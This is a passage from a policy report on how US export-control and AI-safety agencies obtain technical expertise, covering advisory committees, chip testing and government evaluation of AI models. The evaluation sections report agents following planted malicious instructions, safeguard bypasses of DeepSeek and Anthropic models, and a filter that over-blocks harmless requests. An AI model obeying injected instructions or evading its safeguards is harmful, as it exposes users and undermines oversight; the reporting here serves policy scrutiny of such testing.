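Critics of AI policy fellowships worry more about who chooses the advisers than about personal profit. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said this gave one donor's concern with catastrophic AI risk too much influence and drew attention away from harms such as discrimination. They also feared the policies the foundation favoured would help the leading AI companies. Horizon says it does not direct its fellows' work.

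Section 208 does little to resolve this dispute. If a non-profit employs the fellow, the law covers the non-profit's financial interests, but not its donors' financial interests or policy views. A fellow could legally recommend denying an export because of a belief about AI risk that the funder shares.

Licensing officers also have views, and a specialist on a privately funded fellowship may be the only one an agency can get. The agency can ask who funds the fellowship, including any donors with large holdings in chip or AI companies, and make its own choice of fellow from several candidates. It should also require a permanent officer to check the fellow's technical reasoning against the file. These steps would make a funder's influence over who applies easier to see, but would not remove it.

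### Do officials who move to industry decide differently?

Patent examiners are perhaps the closest comparison with licensing officers, because they too are technical specialists who rule on companies' applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. Section 208 would not cover much of this leniency, because it applies only once job negotiations have begun. However, an examiner decides largely alone, whereas three other departments can object to a BIS licence.

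By contrast, deHaan and colleagues found in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) that SEC lawyers who later moved to private law firms had generally pursued tougher enforcement. One explanation is that they wanted to show future employers their skill. An export reviewer could also build a reputation by being rigorous, but licence applicants are among the reviewer's most likely future employers, so the patent study is the better guide to the risk.

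In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) studied how members of US drug advisory committees voted. Members whose only current financial ties were to the company seeking approval tended to favour it, but those who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. An export licensing adviser with ties to several competing companies might also be fairer, but would pose a greater risk to confidential information.

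None of this research covers export licensing, and little of it covers engineers who come from industry and cut their ties. But it does give BIS good reason to record which officers handled which companies' applications and where those officers worked next. GAO could then test whether the officers had treated their later employers differently.

Strict ethics rules mainly exclude people who are unwilling to give up their company ties, and giving them up can be a large sacrifice. Some people argue that the rules leave government with only those who lack current knowledge, and Sankar's case supports this claim for executives who keep their jobs and shares. But an engineer who resigned last month knows almost as much about current chips as one who is on leave, and in the example could do twice as much casework. University and laboratory engineers can also have recent knowledge without a stake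 in an applicant.

BIS can reserve casework for people without such ties. If it needs advice from a company employee on a particular application, it can send them written technical questions without showing them the file, but only if their employer has no stake in the outcome.

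## Using outside bodies: advisory committees, national laboratories and contractors

An engineer on loan from a university can explain why the chips in a large cluster slow down as they wait for data from one another, but a national laboratory with a supercomputer can measure the slowdown. The laboratory can also put a chip designer, a network specialist and a weapons scientist on one question, store classified results in its own secure rooms, and answer questions about the work after one of them has left. A committee drawn from competing companies can tell a licensing agency what is normal across an industry, which an engineer from one company may not know.

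### BIS's technical advisory committees

Technical advisory committees are standing groups of outside specialists who advise the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on control parameters and technology trends. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Secretary appoints the committees and chooses their subjects, except for the one committee the Act names, the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee. Any producer of a controlled item may ask for a committee under BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 730*. A committee cannot meet until Congress has received its charter, according to the regulation as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

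The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026) allows up to 50 members, who receive neither pay nor travel expenses. Industry members may serve at most four years in a row. Many come from companies with a direct interest in the subject. For example, the bureau listed people from the defence research company RTX BBN Technologies, the consulting firm Deloitte and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience on its materials and equipment committee.

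Members of the emerging technology committee need a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence, or the Energy Department's Q clearance. They must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. While they wait for clearance, they can take part in the less secret work. In closed sessions they may discuss changes to the control list that BIS has not yet announced. The charter gives them no role in individual licence applications.

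Outside members serve as representatives of their industry, not as special government employees, so the conflict-of-interest law in section 208 does not cover them. An Nvidia employee on the committee could recommend a performance threshold that determines whether Nvidia's chips need a licence. A special government employee from Nvidia would need a waiver to do that. BIS relies mainly on balanced membership, which lets rivals challenge self-serving advice. This works less well when the companies want the same thing, such as fewer licence requirements.

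BIS expects to spend $27,498 a year on the committee, including about a third of one employee's time. It could not hire an engineer for that money. If all 50 members attended three closed sessions a year of six and a half hours each, BIS would get 975 hours of their time for about $28 an hour, though 50 people in one room produce much less than 50 engineers working separately.

### What the advice has achieved

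Recent changes to controls are hard to trace to a committee's advice. Congress exempted the emerging technology committee from the usual rules on open meetings and public records, and all the committees discuss planned changes in private. When BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, its explanation did not mention a committee. Advice given in a closed session could still have influenced a rule.

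The available evidence comes from people who attended the open sessions. A former official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) that two freight forwarders had dialled in with helpful recommendations on trade rules, and that such callers asked questions the appointed members might not have asked. Felice Laird, a compliance consultant, was less sure that BIS acted on what it heard. In June 2025 she urged the bureau to replace the AI Diffusion Rule or formally revoke it, and said she never received a response. BIS rescinded the rule 17 months later, but it had announced its plan to do so before she spoke.

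William Reinsch, who once ran BIS, argues in CSIS's *Management Matters* that many technology products have a shelf life of only a few years, and that the bureau's experts have to learn about new ones from the people who make them. This is a good reason for BIS to talk to companies, though it could also do so through visits and written questions.

### Meetings in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) technical advisory committees met in 2025 until September, but it is unclear whether any met in 2026. The 2025 calendar on BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page lists 14 meetings with no note of cancellation and 10 that BIS cancelled. Minutes posted in BIS's *TAC Meeting Schedule* (2025) confirm that at least two of the spring meetings took place.

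| Committee | Meetings in 2025 not marked as cancelled | Cancelled in 2025 | Still on BIS's list in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging technology | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Information systems (including chips) | 2 | 2 | No |
| Materials and equipment | 3 | 2 | No |
| Regulations and procedures | 2 | 2 | No |
| Sensors and instrumentation | 2 | 1 | No |
| Transportation | 2 | 2 | No |

BIS had begun to restrict the public part of these meetings by late summer. Export Compliance Daily reported that open sessions had lasted for hours as recently as June, but then lasted less than a minute at each of five consecutive meetings. The regulations committee's open session on 9 September lasted 36 seconds, with the public's lines muted.

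Industry observers dated the change to a June meeting at which a BIS employee told the audience about a planned rule on subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List. Exports to the foreign parties on this US list need a licence, which is usually refused. BIS had some reason to be cautious, since companies that learn of a rule early can rush shipments or reorganise their ownership. But it could have kept unannounced rules out of the open sessions and still taken questions. Several former officials doubted that muting the public complied with the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Their doubts matter most for the other five committees, because the emerging technology committee is exempt from the Act's open-meeting rules.

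BIS then cancelled all seven meetings planned for October to December and gave no reason on its calendar. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November may explain the first six, but not the one in December. In his CSIS article, Reinsch complained that BIS's leaders had let the committees "lie dormant".

*Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee* (2026), a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced a meeting for 2 June 2026, with 15 minutes open to the public and the rest of the day closed. The notice does not show whether the meeting took place. If it did, the next one was due by 30 September, because the committee should meet at least every 120 days under its charter, which BIS renewed in August.

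On 23 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page listed two committees and no upcoming meetings. In 2017 there were seven committees, according to the Bureau's *Technical Advisory Committees; Notice of Recruitment of Private-Sector Members* (2017). One of the two now listed, the Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee, is new and advises on simplifying the regulations. In August, the Bureau's *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)* page showed "Coming soon" in place of members' names.

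Losing the information systems committee matters most for AI chips. The committee advised on electronics, computers and telecommunications, and on whether foreign suppliers offered equivalent products, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)*. The emerging technology committee can take up AI and advanced computing, but it also has to cover biotechnology, quantum technology and advanced materials. BIS therefore had no specialist computing committee on its list when it issued the remote-access rule in November. It can still learn from written public comments, but the rule took effect before the comment period ended.

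### The reform in H.R. 8284

Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, introduced H.R. 8284 in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. It would require BIS to have eight committees, on these subjects:

- computing and information systems, including chips, AI and quantum computing
- biotechnology
- automation, including robotics
- aerospace and space
- advanced materials
- weapons of mass destruction
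- emerging and foundational technologies
- regulations and procedures

Under the bill, members would serve three-year terms, and each committee would have to meet at least every 120 days. Each committee would send an annual assessment and recommendations to Congress and to the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. As introduced, the bill would divide each committee's seats equally among national security experts, industry specialists and academics, according to the text in The Lobby News' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026).

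The equal division would make it harder for companies to dominate a committee. It would also reduce the number of members with current knowledge of commercial products, so BIS would have to choose academics who work closely with the technology. The bill requires members to sign a non-disclosure agreement but not to hold a security clearance. The lack of a clearance requirement would make recruitment easier but limit what uncleared members could discuss.

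If each of the eight committees cost as much as the current emerging technology committee, together they would cost about $220,000 a year, or 56% of what CBO expects one expert to cost under the BIS STRENGTH Act. The true cost would be higher, because someone would have to help write eight assessments a year.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill with an amendment on 22 April, by 43 votes to 1, so its present terms may differ from McCaul's original. In late August, Modern Action, a bill-tracking service, still listed that vote as the latest action. McCaul also offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. It keeps the eight subjects, the three-year terms and the yearly assessments, but is weaker in other respects:

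| | H.R. 8284 as introduced | June amendment to the defence bill |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | One third from each group | The same groups, with no fixed shares |
| Minutes of meetings | Sent to Congress within 30 days | Not required |
| BIS's public webpage | Lists members and meetings | Lists members |
| Commerce's powers after two years | May add committees or change their subjects | May change the number of committees or their subjects |

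The minutes are the most important loss. The emerging technology committee must already meet every 120 days, but that duty achieves little if nobody notices a missed meeting. The minutes would show Congress within months that a committee had stopped meeting, whereas under the June text Congress would find out only when a yearly assessment failed to arrive. Commerce could also reduce the number of committees after two years.

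H.R. 8284, like the STRENGTH Act, will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first. The near-unanimous committee vote suggests that sponsors could revive it.

### National laboratories and defence engineers

The reviewing agencies have their own sources of technical advice. At the Energy Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration reviews licence applications and draws on scientists at national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. A laboratory scientist who has used a high-speed pulse generator, for example, can judge whether a buyer's stated civilian purpose requires such fast pulses. An Energy Department official then decides what to recommend.

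The Defense Department has more of this expertise on its own staff. The Defense Technology Security Administration prepares the department's position on export licences. Its engineers assess what an item can do, and the agency can ask the military services how an adversary might use the item. Because the engineers are permanent officials, they can follow an application from the first review through any dispute. They also work on the arms exports that the State Department licenses, so they can recognise a civilian component that would supply something a weapon lacks.

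Agency reviewers and laboratory scientists can assess only the information they receive. GAO found that BIS kept information on applications in several classified and unclassified systems and did not give the reviewing agencies ready access to all of it. Laboratory scientists have even less direct access, because an Energy Department official has to pass the information on to them. GAO examined BIS's own staffing but not the other departments' technical staff, so its audit does not show how many engineers or laboratory hours support reviews, or how often their advice changes a recommendation.

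Most of the Energy Department's laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, which work for the government under long-term agreements. The Defense Department sponsors others, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Federal contracting rules let these centres see government and company data that ordinary contractors cannot. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use their access to compete with private companies.

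These centres are best at questions that take a team several months to answer. For example, BIS might ask how the speed of the connections between H200s affects how long a cluster takes to train a large model. A laboratory could run the same training job on clusters of different sizes and record the training time as it slowed the connections in stages. Licensing officers could then compare an applicant's proposed cluster with the measurements. They need a benchmark like this because the January 2026 policy sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth.

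If this study took four specialists three months, at an assumed $35,000 per person per month, it would cost $420,000. If BIS used the results in 300 applications, the cost would be $1,400 per application. Commissioning the same study for a single application would cost the full $420,000, and the results would arrive long after the reviewing agencies' 30-day deadline.

BIS would normally need the sponsoring agency's agreement to use one of these centres. The Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, already sponsors one, a cybersecurity centre that MITRE runs. The centres are more independent than an advisory committee, but they can still have conflicts of interest. The Energy Department's laboratories, for example, buy supercomputers built with AMD and Nvidia chips and may not want to upset a supplier. BIS should ask which suppliers a laboratory depends on before it commissions a study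 of their products.

### Contractors and independent testers

Contractors suit work that an agency can specify in advance, such as building a database of chip specifications or tracing a buyer's ownership through company records. They can prepare analysis for a licensing officer, but an official has to make the decision. Consulting firms may also advise exporters, so the contract should require the firm to disclose those clients and keep staff who advise them away from government files. An agency should also know about a firm's other ties to it before signing a contract. Deloitte, for example, estimated the workload of one BIS office in 2021 and had an employee on a BIS advisory committee, though nothing suggests that this affected either job.

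A contract tester has the narrower job of checking whether a product matches its description. BIS's January 2026 policy on H200-class chips for China and Macau depends on such tests. Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory must confirm that the chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and packaged memory capacity are no higher than stated in the licence application. The applicant must also state the chip's peak power consumption, but BIS does not require the laboratory to confirm it.

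The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the export except its testing fee.

However, the exporter chooses the laboratory, receives its certificate and sends it to BIS, so a laboratory that rejects a shipment could lose a customer. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose case-by-case review until they name another. This is a strong penalty, but BIS has to discover a bad test before it can punish the laboratory for it. The rule also sets no test method, minimum sample size or margin of error.

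BIS amended the same part of the regulations in November 2026, but its summary of the changes does not mention laboratory testing.

TSMC manufactures the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to travel to the United States for testing before going on to China. The US government collects a 25% duty on the way, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

### What a chip test can establish

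A test can show that a chip reaches a certain speed, but proving that the chip can go no faster is harder. Suppose a laboratory runs dense eight-bit calculations on an H200 and records 1,500 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 1,500 by the bit length, eight, gives 12,000, well below the TPP of 15,832 in the application. But TPP measures a theoretical peak, and better software might bring the chip closer to it.

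To check the peak, the laboratory has to look at the hardware. The H200 has 528 units for matrix calculations, each of which can perform 1,024 eight-bit multiply-accumulate operations in one clock cycle. Nvidia's advertised speed corresponds to 1.83 billion cycles per second:

528 × 1,024 × 2 × 1.83 billion ≈ 1,979 trillion operations per second

That gives the expected TPP of 15,832. At 2.43 billion cycles per second, the same chip would exceed the policy's limit of 21,000. The laboratory should therefore confirm how many units are active and how fast the clock can run, and check whether a buyer could increase either number by changing the chip's internal software.

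The laboratory may test a sample that it selects from each batch. If a share *p* of the chips exceeds the stated performance and the laboratory tests *n* chips at random, its chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of chips that exceed the stated performance | Chance of detection, 50 tested | Chance of detection, 300 tested |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% |
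| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

Testing one chip is enough to show that a manufacturer has misdescribed the whole product. Sampling is much worse at finding a few powerful chips hidden in a large shipment. If a shipment of 10,000 chips contained ten powerful ones, a laboratory that tested 300 would miss all ten about three times out of four. Ten chips would add little to China's computing power, so BIS could reasonably accept that risk. But a sample of 50 is too small if BIS is worried about smugglers replacing 1% of a shipment.

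The certificate describes the chips as they were at the laboratory. The rule does not require seals or a record of who handled them afterwards, so someone could still swap the chips before they leave the country. BIS could reduce this risk by checking the serial numbers of chips at the port against those of the tested batch.

A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release describes the tests as verifying the chips' "performance and security". But the four figures in the rule all concern performance and memory, so a laboratory could meet the rule's specific requirements without looking for a hidden security flaw. A laboratory also cannot confirm the applicant's promises about US supply and the buyer's customer checks. BIS has to compare those promises with sales records, foundry schedules and the buyer's own procedures.

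BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the applicant's certification by any method it considers appropriate. It could, for example, send a few chips from certified shipments to a national laboratory for a second test. If the results differed from the commercial laboratory's, BIS could investigate that laboratory before it certified many more shipments.

### Which body to ask

The speeds and costs below are rough estimates, except for the committee's meeting interval and budget.

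| | Advisory committee | National laboratory or research centre | Contractor or test laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Meetings up to 120 days apart | Days for a short opinion under an existing agreement, months for a new study | Days for a standard test, months to arrange a new contract |
| Independence | Members represent companies with an interest in the rules | Strong, but some depend on chip suppliers | Depends on who selects the tester and on its other clients |
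| Secrecy | Cleared members, many of whom work for exporters | Cleared staff and secure buildings | Contract limits access, and a chip test does not require the full licence file |
| Cost to the agency | About $27,500 a year | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars per study | An agreed fee, or little if the exporter arranges the test |
| Most suitable question | Where should a threshold be, and what is about to make it obsolete? | What could a buyer do with this item or cluster? | Does this product match its specifications? |

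A difficult subject may need more than one outside body. For example, under the remote-access rule, BIS has to decide when two data centres are linked. A committee with members from several cloud companies could describe how operators normally share work between sites. A national laboratory could measure how much the distance between two sites slows model training, and a contractor could collect records of network connections. A licensing officer would still have to decide whether to believe a particular applicant's description of its data centres.

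An agency has to make these arrangements before the applications arrive. Otherwise it could easily spend its 30 days for review negotiating a contract or waiting for a scientist's clearance. The Energy Department can ask a laboratory for a quick opinion because the agreement, cleared staff and secure communications are already in place. BIS could sign a standing agreement with a laboratory to cover chips and data centres. It would set the rates, name the cleared specialists and require a short written answer within ten days.

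## Testing AI models with the companies that make them

A laboratory can measure an H200 chip without much help from Nvidia. The leading American AI models are harder to examine because most of them run only on computers their developers control. Anyone can pay to send such a model questions, but only the developer can supply a version without safeguards, an unreleased model, or training records.

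The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes an information asymmetry between AI developers and the government. Competition leads developers to keep much of what they know secret, and what gets out tends to reach other experts before officials. This makes it harder for a licensing agency to judge whether foreigners should have access to a model, or how far Chinese models trail American ones. The size of that gap affects the case for controlling chips.

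Governments have mostly responded by setting up institutes, such as CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, that test models by agreement with the developers. In autumn 2026 the US government renamed CAISI, which is part of NIST, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### What the developers provide

CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, and developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced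 or removed.

Evaluators need those versions because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out. They first measure what the model can do, then separately test how well the safeguards hold. Specialists from other agencies can join, and the agreements cover testing in classified environments, where weapons experts can ask secret questions. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement sets no minimum period between handing over a model and releasing it, so evaluators may have little time to test it.

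UK AISI also depends on voluntary access. Its findings often reach the public through system cards, documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. The cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This is weak evidence that CAISI found less, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately and developers choose what the cards include.

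CAISI published some of its own results until the administration stopped it in June 2026. That month President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI was still publishing no research in November.

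Outside partners can still publish their tests. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as a tool for government agencies. Other people can use a published test to repeat the measurement, but it does not show how an unreleased model performed.

### Staff, budgets and pay

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, brought its budget to about $15 million a year. The loan period ended in September, and in November the Associated Press reported a budget of $10 million. The White House has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027.

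NIST's careers page gives no headcount or salaries, but IFP's cost model allows a rough estimate of how many people the money can support. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at $350,000 a year, adds 10% for overheads, and then adds 10% of the new total for contractors and 8% for computing:

Staff = budget ÷ ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18)

On these assumptions, $15 million supports 33 people and $10 million supports 22. The 2027 request would support 59. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million, enough to support about 185 people, to do everything the administration has asked of it.

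| | CAISI | UK AISI | European Commission's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, after about $15 million in fiscal 2026 | About £66 million ($86 million) | Initial budget reportedly €46.5 million, not a yearly figure |
| Staff | 22 to 33, estimated from the budget | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not testers |
| Technical pay | IFP assumes an average of $195,200 | £65,000 to £145,000 advertised in 2025 | Contract specialists start at a little over €4,000 a month before allowances |
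| Main sources of experts | AI companies, universities, other agencies | AI companies, universities, the intelligence services | Fixed-term recruits, national officials on secondment, contractors |

Transformer reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. UK AISI also has closer links to senior officials. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency.

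CAISI has strong specialists too, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But on 30 September 2026 none of its six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. Employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco. CAISI can also host researchers through a National Academies programme and borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. However, IFP regards borrowing as a stopgap that would not staff even a minimal version of the centre.

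Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The ethics rules for licensing officers can address an evaluator's shares in a former employer, but offer no protection against political distrust of that employer.

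The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it depends heavily on temporary staff. Many of its technology specialists are contract staff, who can normally stay no more than six years. National governments also second experts to the Commission, usually for up to four years, and keep paying their salaries. An investigation of a large company can take years, so the specialist who starts one may leave before it ends. In 2025 the Office also sought outside contractors for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, including tests for cyber and weapons risks.

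### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. It compared three models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The evaluation covered the models' capability, cost and security, and whether DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government propaganda.

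DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so CAISI could download the models and run them on its own servers without an agreement with the company or help from it.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How capable are the models? | Tasks in software, cybersecurity, science and other subjects | The best US model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best |
| What do they cost to use? | Cost of reaching a similar score | One US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best |
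| Can outsiders take over an agent? | Malicious instructions placed in material the agent reads | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as those using leading US models |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Plainly malicious requests, with a common method of bypassing safeguards | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94%, the US models with 8% |
| Do they repeat propaganda? | Questions on politically sensitive subjects | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading official narratives |

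A model's benchmark score depends on the software around it, so evaluators try several software setups to find the model's best performance. They also read the model's working, which can run to hundreds of pages, to see whether it solved a problem by trial and error or failed because the question was faulty. Agents, which carry out a series of actions, need even more checking. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that an agent can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake in the process.

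CAISI did not report how many people worked on the DeepSeek study or for how long, but its budget gives an upper limit on the average work per evaluation. If 33 people had done nothing but evaluations from September 2024 to April 2026, the 40 evaluations would have taken an average of 16 or 17 months of one person's work each. The true average must be lower, since the same people also write standards and advise other agencies.

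Part of the gap between 94% and 8% in the security results may come from filters rather than the models themselves. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from the weights alone, while OpenAI and Anthropic run their closed models on their own systems, where they can add filters. The gap still matters to a company that wants to run DeepSeek's weights itself, but it is weaker evidence about the service DeepSeek runs for its own customers.

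Budd cites the study as a reason for American businesses to avoid DeepSeek. It could also inform chip controls by showing what Chinese developers achieve with the hardware they have. Licensing files are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether BIS has used the study in a decision. CAISI published another evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026, about a month before the administration stopped CAISI from publishing.

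### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export law, and CAISI tested at least one of them. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group working on cyber defence. After the release, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

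On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that the letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Treating access to a model as an export was new. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone.

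The technical question was whether the bypass gave an attacker anything that other models did not already provide. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CAISI could have repeated the comparison because some of the other models were already on sale.

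CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer concludes that CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the controls had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The engineers at the Defense and Energy Departments therefore had no formal opportunity to object, which they would have had with an ordinary licence application.

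Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. According to the company, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought so of the old safeguards, its results would have been more useful before the order.

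CAISI's tests may have helped to persuade Lutnick, but the evidence for this is the timing and the account given by Anthropic, the company he had restricted. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes part of his letter, in which he refers to Anthropic's promises to address security risks and report malicious activity but doesn't mention any test.

The government can also influence a release when no licence is required. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave it to a small group of vetted partners.

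### Voluntary commitments and legal powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, and it can evaluate the model if those documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. The provider must then give access, which may include source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. As a last resort, it can restrict the model's sale.

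A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than cooperating with an evaluation would cost.

These powers let the AI Office overcome a developer's refusal to cooperate, but they do not fix its shortage of expertise. The Office has to know which records a developer is likely to keep before it can ask for the right ones, and it needs staff who can interpret them. A specialist who has worked at a leading developer would help with both, so the Office's pay and fixed-term contracts still matter.

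The United States has taken a voluntary approach. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, developers agreed to work with "independent auditors" to check whether their systems behave as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also promised to stop their tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist.

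The companies will choose their auditors, much as chip exporters choose the laboratory that tests their shipments, but BIS can disqualify a chip laboratory. The administration had not said by early November how it would monitor the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, told the Associated Press that relying on internal and hired evaluators leaves the role of government testing unclear.

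Two draft laws would strengthen CAISI's position. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its duties into law and authorise $20 million. The Great American AI Act, which existed only as a discussion draft in July, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license the organisations that audit AI developers. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

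### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has shown how much an outside evaluator can learn when a developer cooperates. From mid-August to late October 2026, it studied Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase probably came from AI itself.

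METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the published findings, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but readers cannot check how it reached them. This matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers disagreed on some points.

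Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for withholding some evidence from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a government evaluator with secure storage and a legal duty of confidentiality.

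METR saw the redacted material but could not publish it. What METR could learn still depended on Anthropic's decisions, including whether to invite it and which records and employees it could consult. METR takes no payment from developers, but its research depends on the model access and free usage they provide.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and it described the important omissions in general terms. CAISI and UK AISI should insist on the same right, so that officials reading their reports know when a conclusion rests on evidence the developer has withheld from publication.

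### Partnership and independence

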